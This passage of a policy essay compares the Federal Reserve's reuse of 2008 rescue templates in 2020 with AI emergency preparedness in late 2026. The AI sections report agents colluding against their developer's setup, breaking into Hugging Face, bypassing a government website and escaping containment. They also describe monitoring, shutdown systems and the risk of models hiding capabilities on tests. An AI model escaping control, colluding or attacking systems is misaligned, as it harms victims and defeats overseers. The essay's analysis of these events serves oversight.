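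The Fed considered closing the gap. Singh said the money fund facility could have accepted second-tier paper, among other assets, if the stress had become extreme, but that this would have been a new and complex operation.

The Treasury market was a bigger surprise. In most crises investors buy Treasuries because they are safe, and they did so until 9 March 2020, when the yield on ten-year Treasuries reached a record low of 0.55 percent. Then they began selling even Treasuries to raise cash, and by 18 March the yield had risen to 1.20 percent. Mutual funds sold to pay departing investors. Foreign central banks sold about $150 billion in March, according to Singh. Hedge funds abandoned trades that relied on small price differences between Treasuries and futures. Dealers bought much of what others sold until they were close to their limits.

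None of the revived facilities could absorb selling on this scale, so the Fed bought the bonds itself. Its purchases of Treasuries rose to about $70 billion a day in late March. It bought more than $2 trillion of Treasuries and mortgage-backed securities between 13 March and 30 April. Its first bond-buying programme after the 2008 crisis had totalled about $1.7 trillion.

The Fed had a template for carrying out the purchases. It used its usual auctions, trading system and dealers, and it had bought Treasuries to steady the market in 1939, 1958 and 1970. Its reason for buying so fast was new. After 2008 the Fed had mainly wanted to lower long-term interest rates, so a steady pace made sense. In 2020 it wanted trading to work again, so it adjusted the amounts to market conditions, sometimes from one day to the next. It also paid for some mortgage securities faster than usual because sellers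 needed the cash. In seven of its 330 Treasury auctions that year, dealers offered less than the Fed had planned to buy. All seven fell between 20 March and 9 April, which suggests that by then the Fed was sometimes buying faster than investors wanted to sell.

The Fed therefore dealt with the least familiar problem of March 2020 faster than with some familiar ones, because its staff bought Treasuries routinely.

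### Templates the Fed left unused

In late February Singh's teams also considered the Term Securities Lending Facility (TSLF), which had lent Treasuries to dealers in 2008. Dealers wanted Treasuries then because they could easily borrow cash against them. In the week to 18 March 2020, dealers held $222 billion of Treasury notes and bonds, close to a record, and were struggling to take more. Lending them more would have done little to help. Kelly suggested to Singh that the Fed had not revived the TSLF because investors were not rushing into Treasuries as they had in 2008. Singh did not comment on that explanation, but the dealers' holdings support it.

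The case against reviving the Term Auction Facility was less clear, because banks were still reluctant to be seen borrowing at the discount window. In 2020 the Fed encouraged the largest banks to borrow at the same time so that none would stand out. It also changed how it published the loans so that outsiders could not easily guess who had borrowed. Singh recalled that eight banks borrowed together and that borrowing rose from about $3 billion in February to $100 billion in March. These figures are from memory and may be too high.

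The Fed also drew up options for its new facilities in case the crisis got worse. It could have bought corporate bonds faster under the existing term sheet, but buying longer-dated or lower-rated bonds would have required a new term sheet. It considered buying mutual funds' assets and existing municipal bonds, and accepting riskier bonds in the TALF. Singh's teams had looked at how much staff time some of these changes would take. Adding newly issued bonds backed by pools of commercial mortgages, for example, would have needed only a moderate amount.

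## What does it cost to keep a rescue plan ready?

The main drawback of keeping a rescue plan ready may be that others come to expect a rescue. If money market funds and companies think the Fed will step in again, they have less reason to prepare for a crisis themselves. Staff time is probably a smaller drawback, and the New York Fed can rehearse an operation with very little money. In October 2026, it arranged a term repo exercise of just $67 million, according to EconoTimes' *New York Fed's Oct. 20 Overnight Repo Operations Draw No Bids* (2026).

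### How an expected rescue changes behaviour

Economists call this problem moral hazard. *The Official Sector's Response to the Coronavirus Pandemic and Moral Hazard* (Liberty Street Economics, 2020) explains that it can arise when people in a market do not bear the bad consequences of the risks they take. Expecting future help can encourage them to take even more risk.

Suppose the manager of a prime fund could move $1 billion from debt that matures within a week into three-month commercial paper, which yields 0.05 percentage points more, or an extra $500,000 a year. In a run, the fund might have to sell the paper early at a loss of 1 percent, or $10 million. If a run comes every 12 years, the gap between 2008 and 2020, the expected loss is about $830,000 a year, so the move isn't worth making. But if the manager expects the Fed to lend banks the money to buy the paper at amortized cost,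 as it did in both runs, the manager can expect to lose nothing in a run and keep the extra $500,000 a year.

Normally, investors might avoid a fund that held so little cash. But if they also expect a rescue, they can pick the fund with the highest yield, and cautious managers lose customers.

Companies face a similar choice. Suppose a manufacturer with $400 million of commercial paper pays a bank 0.1 percent of that amount a year for a credit line to use if it can't sell new paper. Over 12 years the line costs $4.8 million. Registering with the Fed's commercial paper facility in 2020 would have cost the same company $400,000, paid once, after the crisis had started. A company that was sure the facility would return might drop the credit line. That would be risky, because the 2020 facility took four weeks to open and excluded most issuers without a top rating.

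Some critics think investors already count on the Fed to rescue them. The Money Illusion's *Robert Hetzel on Fed policy and moral hazard* quotes Jonah Crane, a former Treasury official, who said in 2020 that money fund investors "can just assume that the Fed is going to backstop them". Money and Banking's *SEC Money Market Fund Reform Proposals Fall Far Short, Again* argues that repeated rescues encourage managers to behave in ways that make the next crisis more likely, and that the Fed cannot credibly promise not to intervene.

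If that is right, it weakens the case for throwing the plans away. Managers expect a rescue because they have seen two, so they would still expect one if the New York Fed threw out its files, though the next rescue would probably be slower and clumsier. Keeping the plans ready could still make moral hazard somewhat worse, because a fund that expects help within days can hold less cash than one that expects to wait weeks.

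### Did money funds take more risk after 2008?

There is decent evidence, however, that the guarantee in the first rescue did not make fund managers reckless straight away. Strahan and Tanyeri (2015), in *Once Burned, Twice Shy*, studied 27 funds that had to sell assets after Lehman failed because withdrawals exceeded the cash coming in. These funds sold their safest holdings first, which left them with riskier and longer-dated ones. Over the next quarter they cut risk by more than other funds did, even though the Treasury had just guaranteed their investors' money. But we would expect managers to be most careful in the months after a frightening run, and complacency could take years to develop.

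By 2020, fund managers had had more than a decade to take on more risk in the expectation of another rescue. Li and colleagues compared institutional prime funds shortly before the 2008 and 2020 runs and found that they held similar shares of risky assets, with slightly more in weekly liquid assets in 2020. Regulation may have kept managers from taking more risk than they had in 2008. In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) set the first minimums for liquid assets, at 10 percent of a fund's total assets for daily liquid assets and 30 percent for weekly ones. It also cut the maximum average maturity of a fund's holdings from 90 days to 60.

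Still, most funds held well over the weekly minimum. According to the New York Fed's review, the funds that later used the 2020 facility had an average of 41.7 percent in weekly liquid assets at the end of February, and the other prime funds had 43.6 percent, a difference that is not statistically significant. The two groups differed much more in their investors, since 63 percent of the users were institutional funds, compared with 22 percent of the rest. So the Fed seems mainly to have rescued funds with nervous investors rather than unusually careless funds.

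Investors can't have been very confident of a rescue either, or they would have had little reason to run in March 2020. Their managers may have been more confident, but their portfolios show little sign of it.

After the 2020 rescue, institutional funds again became more cautious at first, keeping their weekly liquid assets above the February level from early April. Their later holdings are hard to interpret because the SEC raised the required minimums in 2023.

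### How the 2014 rule encouraged people to leave early

The SEC wanted its 2014 reforms to let prime funds survive a crisis without emergency help. The rule allowed a fund to charge redemption fees or suspend redemptions if its weekly liquid assets fell below 30 percent. Below 10 percent, the fund had to charge a 1 percent fee unless its board decided that this would hurt investors. Kara Stein, an SEC commissioner, warned at the time that the change "could actually increase an investor's incentive to redeem". Two of the five commissioners voted against the rule.

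Suppose a $10 billion fund has $4 billion in weekly liquid assets and uses them to pay investors who leave. After about $1.4 billion of withdrawals, it has $2.6 billion of liquid assets out of $8.6 billion, or 30 percent. A company that needs its cash for next week's payroll has to withdraw it before the fund reaches that level. If the fund had started with $5 billion in liquid assets, other investors could have withdrawn about $2.9 billion before it fell to 30 percent.

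Investors in less liquid funds therefore had more reason to withdraw quickly. Cipriani and La Spada estimate that funds with a liquid share 10 percentage points lower had daily outflows 1.1 percentage points higher. For this fund, that would mean losing another $110 million a day.

Li and colleagues ran a similar test on both crises. They found that a liquid share 10 points lower was associated with about 1.4 points more in daily outflows in 2020, relative to normal times, and about 0.2 points more in 2008, when there was no threshold. They also quote a report in which BlackRock, the investment firm, told clients in 2020 that the liquid share had become an "amber flashing light".

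The threshold also discouraged managers from using the cash they had set aside for a run. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Sullivan & Cromwell Discusses SEC Amendments to Rules Governing Money Market Funds* (2023) says it probably gave them a reason to sell less liquid assets at poor prices to keep the liquid share up. Only one fund fell below 30 percent in March 2020. It did not charge a fee or suspend withdrawals, but investors kept leaving and it decided to close that July.

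An article from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that the threshold forced the Fed to rescue the funds, because the Fed did not want to see what would happen if one used these powers. It cites Dan Awrey, a law professor, who thought the funds' boards had stared down the Fed and "the Fed blinked". If so, a rule intended to prevent rescues helped cause one. It is less clear that the rule made the whole run bigger, since prime funds had lost a similar share of their assets in 2008 without it. The rule may mostly have changed which funds investors left first.

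### What changed in 2023

In July 2023 the SEC removed the power to suspend withdrawals in this way and stopped tying fees to the 30 percent threshold. The commissioners again voted three to two, according to the Mutual Fund Directors Forum's *SEC Adopts Money Market Fund Reforms Including Mandatory Liquidity Fee* (2023).

| | 2014 rules | 2023 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum daily liquid assets | 10% | 25% |
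| Minimum weekly liquid assets | 30% | 50% |
| Suspending withdrawals when liquidity runs low | Allowed below 30% weekly liquid assets | Removed |
| Compulsory fee | 1% below 10% weekly liquid assets, unless the board objected | For institutional prime and tax-exempt funds, when net withdrawals exceed 5% in a day |

Ropes & Gray's *SEC Adopts Money Market Fund Reforms and Changes to Reporting Requirements* (2023) explains that the new compulsory fee must reflect the fund's estimate of what the withdrawals cost it. Suppose investors withdraw $800 million from a $10 billion institutional fund in one day, and the fund estimates that raising the cash costs 0.5 percent. The departing investors together pay $4 million. Without the fee, the remaining investors would bear that cost, and avoiding it is one of the main reasons to leave a fund early.

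But an investor who leaves the day before, when withdrawals are still under $500 million, pays no fee. Mark Uyeda, an SEC commissioner, warned that the fee could make runs worse, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Finalizes Amendments to Money Market Fund Rules*. He could be right, although investors can't see the new trigger coming as easily as the old one. Funds published their weekly liquid assets every day, but nobody outside a fund knows how much other investors will withdraw tomorrow.

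The higher minimums seem like the more useful change. Institutional prime funds lost about a third of their assets in March 2020. A fund that started with half its assets in weekly liquid form could have paid out that much without selling anything at a loss, though some funds lost more. The new rules don't seem to have been tested yet by a run like those of 2008 and 2020, so most of what we can say about how well they work is prediction.

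### Who bears the cost of a rescue?

The main reply to the moral hazard argument is that a run also hurts people who took none of the risk. Manufacturers and their employees do not choose how much cash a money fund holds. If the Fed had refused to help in March 2020 to discourage fund managers from taking such risks again, it would also have hurt companies that could not sell commercial paper to cover their payroll.

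Liberty Street Economics argues that moral hazard was probably a more serious concern in 2008 than in 2020. One reason is that bad mortgage lending helped cause the 2008 crisis, while the pandemic began outside finance. I expect this to reassure us more about airlines than about money funds, because a fund chooses how much cash to keep, whatever starts the run.

The Fed can also limit reliance by charging more than borrowers would pay in normal markets and by closing its facilities when the emergency ends. This worked fairly well in 2020. The money fund facility made its last loan on 23 April, a month after it opened, and banks repaid all the loans with interest. Dealers also borrowed much less once markets calmed.

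However, if the aim was to change how money funds behave, the penalty rate fell on the wrong firms. The banks paid it, while a manager who had held too little cash sold the fund's paper at amortized cost and paid no direct charge. Closing the facility quickly doesn't fix this, because the manager only needs it to reopen in the next run. Charging funds a fee every year, even in calm years, would affect their choices more directly.

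### A plan, a standing facility or a reform

The Fed and other regulators can prepare for a run in at least three ways, and they have tried all of them since 2008.

| | Plan on the shelf | Standing facility | Reform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | The 2008 lending facilities after they closed | Standing Repo Facility | Higher liquid asset minimums for money funds |
| Wait for help in a crisis | Days or weeks | Hours | None, if the reform works |
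| Cost in quiet years | Staff time and some moral hazard | Some reliance on the Fed, if it lends too cheaply | Lower yields for investors |
| Main weakness | May suit only the last crisis | Covers few kinds of asset | May create new reasons to run |

Reform is the most attractive of these options in theory, but removing the need for a rescue would mean changing what money funds sell. Li and colleagues mention two older proposals. One would make funds hold capital to absorb losses. The other would temporarily hold back a small part of each investor's recent balance, so that people who left early would still share in any losses. Either would make a fund less like cash. Crane Data, which tracks the industry, summarises a study by Baes, Bouveret and Schaanning whose model implies that a fund in a crisis cannot both pay investors on demand and protect them from losses. They estimated that most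 funds could not have met withdrawals of more than 30 percent in mid-March 2020.

The main argument for a standing facility is speed. Logan said in 2021 that announcements can calm investors who are worried about the future, but not a firm that needs cash today. Even a response that is "fairly ready for deployment" may reach such a firm too late.

### Four years of persuading dealers to borrow

The Fed created the Standing Repo Facility in July 2021 and now calls it standing repo operations. Twice a day, primary dealers and some banks can borrow cash overnight against Treasuries, agency debt and agency mortgage-backed securities. The Fed charges a rate at the top of its target range, so borrowing privately is normally cheaper.

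For years hardly anyone used the Fed's standing repo facility. On 29 October 2025 it lent slightly over $10 billion, a record at the time but only about 1% of the roughly $1 trillion that firms borrowed each day in one part of the repo market (Derby (2025), in *Fed's Standing Repo Facility hits record high as policy meeting outcome looms*). Lending reached $50.35 billion two days later and $74.6 billion on 31 December (Derby (2025), in *Year end sees record borrowing from Fed's standing repo operation*). Lending then fell back for most of 2026, and on 20 October nobody bid.

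*Fed Standing Repo Usage Hits Highest Since December 2025* (Cloud Y, 2026) links the quiet months to the Fed's purchases of short-term Treasuries, which had added cash to the banking system since December 2025. On 30 November 2026, firms borrowed $41.7 billion. Dealers often cut back their repo business at the end of a month, and payments for new Treasuries took $82 billion out of the banking system that day. The Fed did not have to vote on a facility, write a term sheet or announce anything to make these loans.

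Firms have still been reluctant to borrow. In New York Fed's *Surveys Suggest Improved Willingness by Counterparties to Use Standing Repo Operations* (2026), the typical dealer said it would use the operations once private rates were 10 basis points higher than the Fed's. On a $1 billion overnight loan, 10 basis points is worth

$1 billion × 0.10% × 1/360 = about $2,800.

The typical bank wanted a gap of 25 basis points, down from 38 in the previous survey. Dealers mainly disliked having to show the loans on their balance sheets without being able to offset them against other trades. They also disliked the law that requires the Fed to name borrowers after two years.

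The Fed has worked to reduce this reluctance. It added a morning operation in June 2025, and in November John Williams, president of the New York Fed, met dealers to discuss the facility (Bloomberg's *Fed's Williams Discussed SRF Facility With Primary Dealers* (2025)). In December the Fed dropped the $500 billion limit on total daily lending, according to EconReporter's *Standing Repo Facility Watch* (2025). Even a facility that is always open needs upkeep, because firms that avoid it in normal times may hesitate to use it in a crisis.

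The facility creates little moral hazard because it lends only against very safe assets. For the same reason, it could not have replaced the four facilities that the Fed revived in 2020. The Fed can lend against government-backed securities at any time, but it can use Section 13(3) only in emergencies, so it could not keep the commercial paper facility open between crises. William Nelson, a former Fed official who now works for the Bank Policy Institute, a banking trade group, wants Congress to change this. He argued at a 2020 conference that the Fed should be able to buy high-quality commercial paper directly, which he thought would be simpler, faster and safer for taxpayers than lending to banks so that they buy it. The Mercatus Center published the conference proceedings as *A Fed for Next Time*.

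### Published rules or discretion?

The Cato Institute, which organised that conference, complained instead in its introduction that the Fed's emergency programmes were improvised and that "we no longer know how it will deal with" crises. This complaint fits the corporate bond and Main Street facilities better than the revived ones, whose terms anyone could have looked up. But even with the revived facilities, nobody outside the Fed could know in advance whether or when it would bring them back.

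Jeremy Kronick, an economist at the C.D. Howe Institute in Canada, suggested opening a facility only when specific measures of market-wide stress reach a set level. Banks would then have to get through the start of a crisis on their own, which should limit moral hazard. Borrowing would also look less like a sign of weakness, because the whole market would visibly be in trouble. The Bank of Canada already had a facility that it could activate when conditions were bad enough, but it did not publish the criteria for doing so.

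The 2014 money fund rule shows a risk of this idea. When investors know the level at which something important will happen, they act before the market reaches it. If everyone knew that the Fed would start buying commercial paper at a spread of 150 basis points, investors might refuse to buy any at 140 and wait for the Fed. The Fed could also choose the wrong measure. Someone designing a lending trigger after 2008 would probably have based it on failing banks and a rush into Treasuries, but in March 2020 the banks were sound and investors were selling Treasuries.

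In 2002 Nelson prepared a detailed playbook for the Fed called the Survival Binder, with responses to a range of possible crises and instructions for using every tool. None of his scenarios looked like the crisis that began in 2007, and he had not imagined the broad lending to non-banks that became a central part of the response. Until 2007 he had confidently told people that the Fed would never make a Section 13(3) loan. He concluded that the Fed's tools have to be flexible. Logan similarly argued for keeping a wide range of tools, since each crisis unfolds differently.

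Both had spent years working at the Fed, which may have made them more willing to trust it with discretion. But Nelson wanted to stop it from lending to special purpose vehicles that the Treasury had invested in, because Congress could use them to support its favourite industries. The Fed had used this arrangement for commercial paper in 2020.

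## What plans and powers exist for an AI emergency in late 2026?

The Fed entered the crisis of 2007 with a legal power to lend, lawyers who had studied that power for years and staff who moved money every day, even though Nelson's Survival Binder had not predicted the crisis. Governments would enter an AI emergency with much less. Here, an AI emergency means harm from an AI system, under way or imminent, requiring action within hours or days. This includes criminals using a model to shut down hospital computers, but not job losses over several years, however serious.

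A response needs a warning, legal authority, a measure that is ready to use, people who can carry it out and a way to explain it to the public. The table shows the situation in early December 2026.

| | Written | Used so far | Missing or unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | State deadlines for incident reports, OpenAI's alert targets | Company alerts, voluntary disclosures | A general duty to tell governments within hours |
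| Legal authority | EU powers over general-purpose models, US export controls | Export controls, in June 2026 | A US law designed for the purpose |
| Measures | Developers' safety frameworks, OpenAI's halt system | OpenAI's two training pauses | A way to recall a model that people have already downloaded |
| People | OpenAI's on-call teams, a federal task force | OpenAI's teams, three outside investigators | A public account of who in the US government would act |
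| Public explanation | OpenAI's disclosure policy | Incident reports | The US testing framework |

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, takes up much of the table because it had the best-known accidents and then published a lot about them.

### Deadlines and the speed of an attack

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will set a 72-hour deadline starting in January 2027.

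In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out long tasks using software tools) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents began exchanging messages on 8 July, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack, which began on 11 July and wound down the next day.

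If New York's deadline had already applied, and the clock had started with the first message on the evening of 8 July, the report would have been due on the evening of 11 July, when hundreds of agents were already attacking. California's 15 days would have run out on 23 July, 11 days after the attack wound down. Both reports could have come later than these dates, because a developer has to notice an incident before it can report one.

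Lawyers could argue either way about whether California's law covered the intrusion. Most of its definition of a critical safety incident depends on death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, unless this happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour. The July agents were in an evaluation, but it was designed to test hacking rather than deception, so the exception might not apply.

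OpenAI had an earlier sign of trouble. The agents passed their messages through an internal service for installing software. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report on OpenAI's safety measures, says that this service became unstable and stopped on 4 July, and that staff began a security response the next day. But OpenAI went ahead with the hacking test, and the agents could still reach the service. An official who received a report on 5 July would have learned that software was misbehaving, but not that agents would attack another company six days later.

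Other warnings came much later. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent bypassed restrictions on an Australian government website for Medicare statistics. The authorities heard about it only in September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed individual patient records. On 16 September, Fried and Sabin reported in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (2026) that the company was introducing a process for staff to report safety problems internally.

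| Warning or deadline | Time |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring alert during an escape on 20 September | Within 15 minutes |
| OpenAI's target for issuing an alert once monitoring picks up a concern | 30 minutes |
| First message to large-scale attack, July | Under three days |
| New York's deadline, from January 2027 | 72 hours |
| California's ordinary deadline | 15 days |
| Notice to Australian authorities of the June breach | At least two months |

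A report that arrives after two weeks can still help other developers look for the same weakness, which matters because the problem extends beyond OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically. LawAI, a legal research group, has called for mandatory reporting because it considers voluntary reports insufficient. In an emergency, though, the first useful warning would probably have to come from the developer's own monitoring or from the victim.

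### Who can order a model off the market?

The European Union has the clearest written authority. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose AI models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. The Commission has not yet publicly used these powers to remove a model.

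It is less clear how far these powers apply to work inside a laboratory. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Commission could more easily act against a dangerous product than a dangerous training run. The model most active in the July intrusion was an internal one that OpenAI did not plan to release. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet Californian and European requirements, applies to models it has released and only "in some cases" to those it uses internally.

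The United States has no comparable statute. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department instead used export controls, which restrict what Americans may supply to foreigners, against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, calls the action a "chaotic federal ban on foreigners" using Claude Fable 5. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, writes that the government forced Anthropic to pull its two most powerful models from the market. Both descriptions could be right if Anthropic could not reliably tell foreign users from American ones and so had to switch the models off for everyone. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days.

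Officials had put an old law to a new use, much like the Fed did with Section 13(3) in 2008. But Congress had written Section 13(3) for emergencies, and the Fed's lawyers had been drafting agreements for it since 1988. Export controls had no published test for when an AI model had become too dangerous to stay on sale, or for when it could go back on sale. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary published the next day, called the result an "arbitrary, post-hoc system". It also noted that Anthropic thought the government should be able to block unsafe releases, so the company's objection was to how officials had used their power.

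It is unclear whether the June action responded to an emergency. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy think tank, attributes it to security fears. Transformer's commentator suspected that officials were not seriously alarmed and were continuing a feud with Anthropic over its limits on military use of Claude. The episode proved that the government could get a model withdrawn, but without a published test, officials can use that authority to pursue a grudge as easily as to address a real danger. The James Madison Institute raises a related objection to vetting models before release, arguing that officials who control a company's access to revenue can extract concessions from it.

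Officials soon used similar pressure again. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed it would initially release its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group that the government had vetted. The company said it did not want such vetting to become the norm, but accepted it to get wider access approved.

Neither action fits easily with the executive order that President Trump had signed on 2 June. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* points to Section 3(c), which says that nothing in the order authorises "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The legal site Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed such a system without a statute, and that courts would quickly have blocked it. That may be true of a general permit system, but the Commerce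 Department was still able to use a different law against one company ten days after the order.

All of these powers work best on a model that runs on its developer's own servers. Suppose attackers are using a model to shut down hospital computers. If the developer hosts the model, it can close the attackers' accounts or switch the model off, and the Commerce Department could in principle order it to. But if the attackers have downloaded the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, they can run it on their own machines. An order to the developer might stop new downloads but would not stop the attack.

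Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, makes the same point about lost control, though he thinks export controls can still help if governments apply them at the right chokepoints. The US testing framework does not cover open models. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer, an AI lobbyist, saying that the framework "was never going to be the right tool" for advanced Chinese models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen. The framework depends on developers' cooperation, so it can do little about developers who have no reason to cooperate. This leaves the US government with no prepared measure for some of the most widely available models.

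### The two pauses at OpenAI

Companies can stop their own models without waiting for any of this, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face intrusion. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), staff first halted research runs in which the company's most advanced models could run code or use tools that might reach the internet. They soon restored a more limited way to run code, then checked each type of work before letting it resume.

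OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning (in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold when it announced the pause on 18 August.

A written plan, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, played some part in the decision. It sets capability levels at which the company must add safeguards. At the highest level, "Critical", the safeguards must cover development as well as release. On 7 August staff concluded that an unreleased model called Astra might have reached that level for hacking. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at that point, and the company had never before paused development over safety.

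This is the closest AI parallel to the Fed reusing a 2008 plan. However, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework, most of which dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

In August the company also described a procedure for the next alarm. If its monitoring finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

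Less than five weeks later, OpenAI needed to stop a run quickly. On 20 September an agent in a restricted training environment found a gap in the network filters and sent a question to an outside chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. But the automatic shutdown failed, TechSpot reports, and the run continued another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. If this was a top-priority alert, staff took about five times as long as the procedure allowed. The delay was probably harmless, because the agent was only trying to answer a research question.

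OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, writes that OpenAI's security upgrades after the July attack had proved insufficient. The company added blocks in two independent layers of its network and decided to retrain the model involved from scratch.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that can now halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. It acts on the servers that run the models, so it works whether or not a researcher has built a stop function into a program. If Control Room fails, the models' output stops too. The delay occurs because each job keeps using a stored permission until its next check, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

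The halt now takes 35 seconds, a small part of the response time. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting something, and allows another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the full response would take a little over an hour. That would have been fast enough to interrupt the July attack, provided the monitoring had detected it and staff had been willing to stop thousands of expensive runs on incomplete evidence. The monitoring also uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models it monitors.

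Control Room covers research, so it would not switch off a model that customers are using. For released models, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, relies more on training models to behave well, filters that block dangerous requests, and investigating suspicious users afterwards. The company continues to test its research containment by having teams of its strongest models try to break out. These tests are useful for checking the barriers, but the weak point on 20 September came after the alert had gone out.

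### Other developers and the government's framework

Anthropic told Axios in August that its safeguards prevent behaviour that might make a pause necessary. This is hard to accept at face value, because TechSpot reports that Anthropic admitted its own agents escaped a test environment and hacked three organisations. Its safeguards may have improved since then, but the incident would also have been a good reason to have a pause ready.

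Most large developers have some kind of plan. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assesses the frameworks that 12 companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul. It uses 65 weighted criteria, adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries and grouped under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. Emergency response is not one of the four headings. A company could carefully describe which capabilities would worry it and still not know who can shut down a run in the middle of the night. Stelling and colleagues also note that new laws increasingly build these frameworks into their reporting requirements, so any gaps matter more.

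The US government's main plan is to test models before release. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the June order required national security agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and then a process for developers to ask whether an unreleased model qualifies for the framework. According to De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026), a group led by the National Security Agency was to design the framework, and developers would give the government access to their models for up to 30 days before release.

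Such a test might prevent some emergencies, but it does little about a model that proves dangerous after release, and even less about one that escapes while its developer is testing or training it, as happened at OpenAI in July and September. The order also set up a clearinghouse where AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can share information about software flaws and fixes, again voluntarily. That could be valuable during an attack, because a fix protects a hospital whichever model the attackers are using.

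In 2020 the Fed used plans it had already written. The Trump administration instead restricted Anthropic's models and GPT-5.6 in June and reportedly finished its framework only in early August, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The framework may therefore include lessons from June, but few people outside the government can check.

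### Who would carry out a response?

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decisions. This process suits a planned release better than an attack in progress. For urgent alarms, the company relies on its monitoring system to page teams that can pause the work themselves.

There was very little outside help in July and August. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, arrived at OpenAI on 29 July, more than two weeks after the attack had ended. The visit was planned for two days but lasted six. They had more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 long transcripts to examine, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. Their remit was to find out what the agents involved in the attack had done, and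 it did not cover OpenAI's own investigation process or repairs. They also needed an invitation from OpenAI, and METR acknowledges that it made some decisions about the report partly to avoid discouraging future invitations.

The government's preparations are harder to judge. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which helps protect American networks, published an *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025 after running two exercises with companies. It guides the voluntary sharing of information about cyber incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI. The playbook would help people find out what was happening in an emergency, but it gives nobody the power to stop a model.

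On 4 October 2026 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Washington Examiner. Putting one person in charge could save time, because responsibility has been split between agencies, with the Commerce Department taking the June action and the National Security Agency leading work on the framework. But Singh managed as a newcomer in March 2020 because Logan and others around him had been through 2008. Few officials probably have similar experience with AI, since the government has forced a model off the market only once.

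### What would the public hear?

OpenAI's written policy for disclosing incidents lets any employee propose that the company publish one, and the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements among staff. OpenAI and METR both published long reports on the Hugging Face intrusion on 26 August, about six weeks after it ended. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report, though METR says it disclosed any removal that was important to its conclusions. The reports are useful to researchers, but they came far too late to help another company decide whether to disconnect something in July.

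The US framework was still unpublished in the autumn. In *The Many Open Questions*, written for the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) pointed out in October that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who was allowed to read it or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. The advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued for information about the framework, according to *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026). In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* newsletter had described the broader US approach as a "shadow AI policy" of interventions in individual companies without clear rules.

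The hacking benchmark can reasonably be kept secret, because a developer that knew the questions could train a model to pass or to hide what it can do. There seems to be much less reason to hide the list of covered models or the rules for restoring one. Most of the New York Fed's Doomsday Book is still confidential, but when the Fed opened a facility in 2020, it published a term sheet so companies could check whether they qualified and what they would pay. A hospital or bank that relied on Claude Fable 5 on 12 June had no similar document showing how long the model would be unavailable.

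## What would an AI equivalent of the 2008 templates contain?

An AI template would need the same four parts that the Fed reused in 2020: published terms, a legal argument, arrangements with outside firms, and experienced people. Officials could probably draft the terms in a few weeks, and a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), already contains many of them. Making sure that a developer can carry out a narrow restriction when ordered is harder. Anthropic could not do so in June 2026, so an order about foreign users led to everyone losing access.

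### Matching the parts

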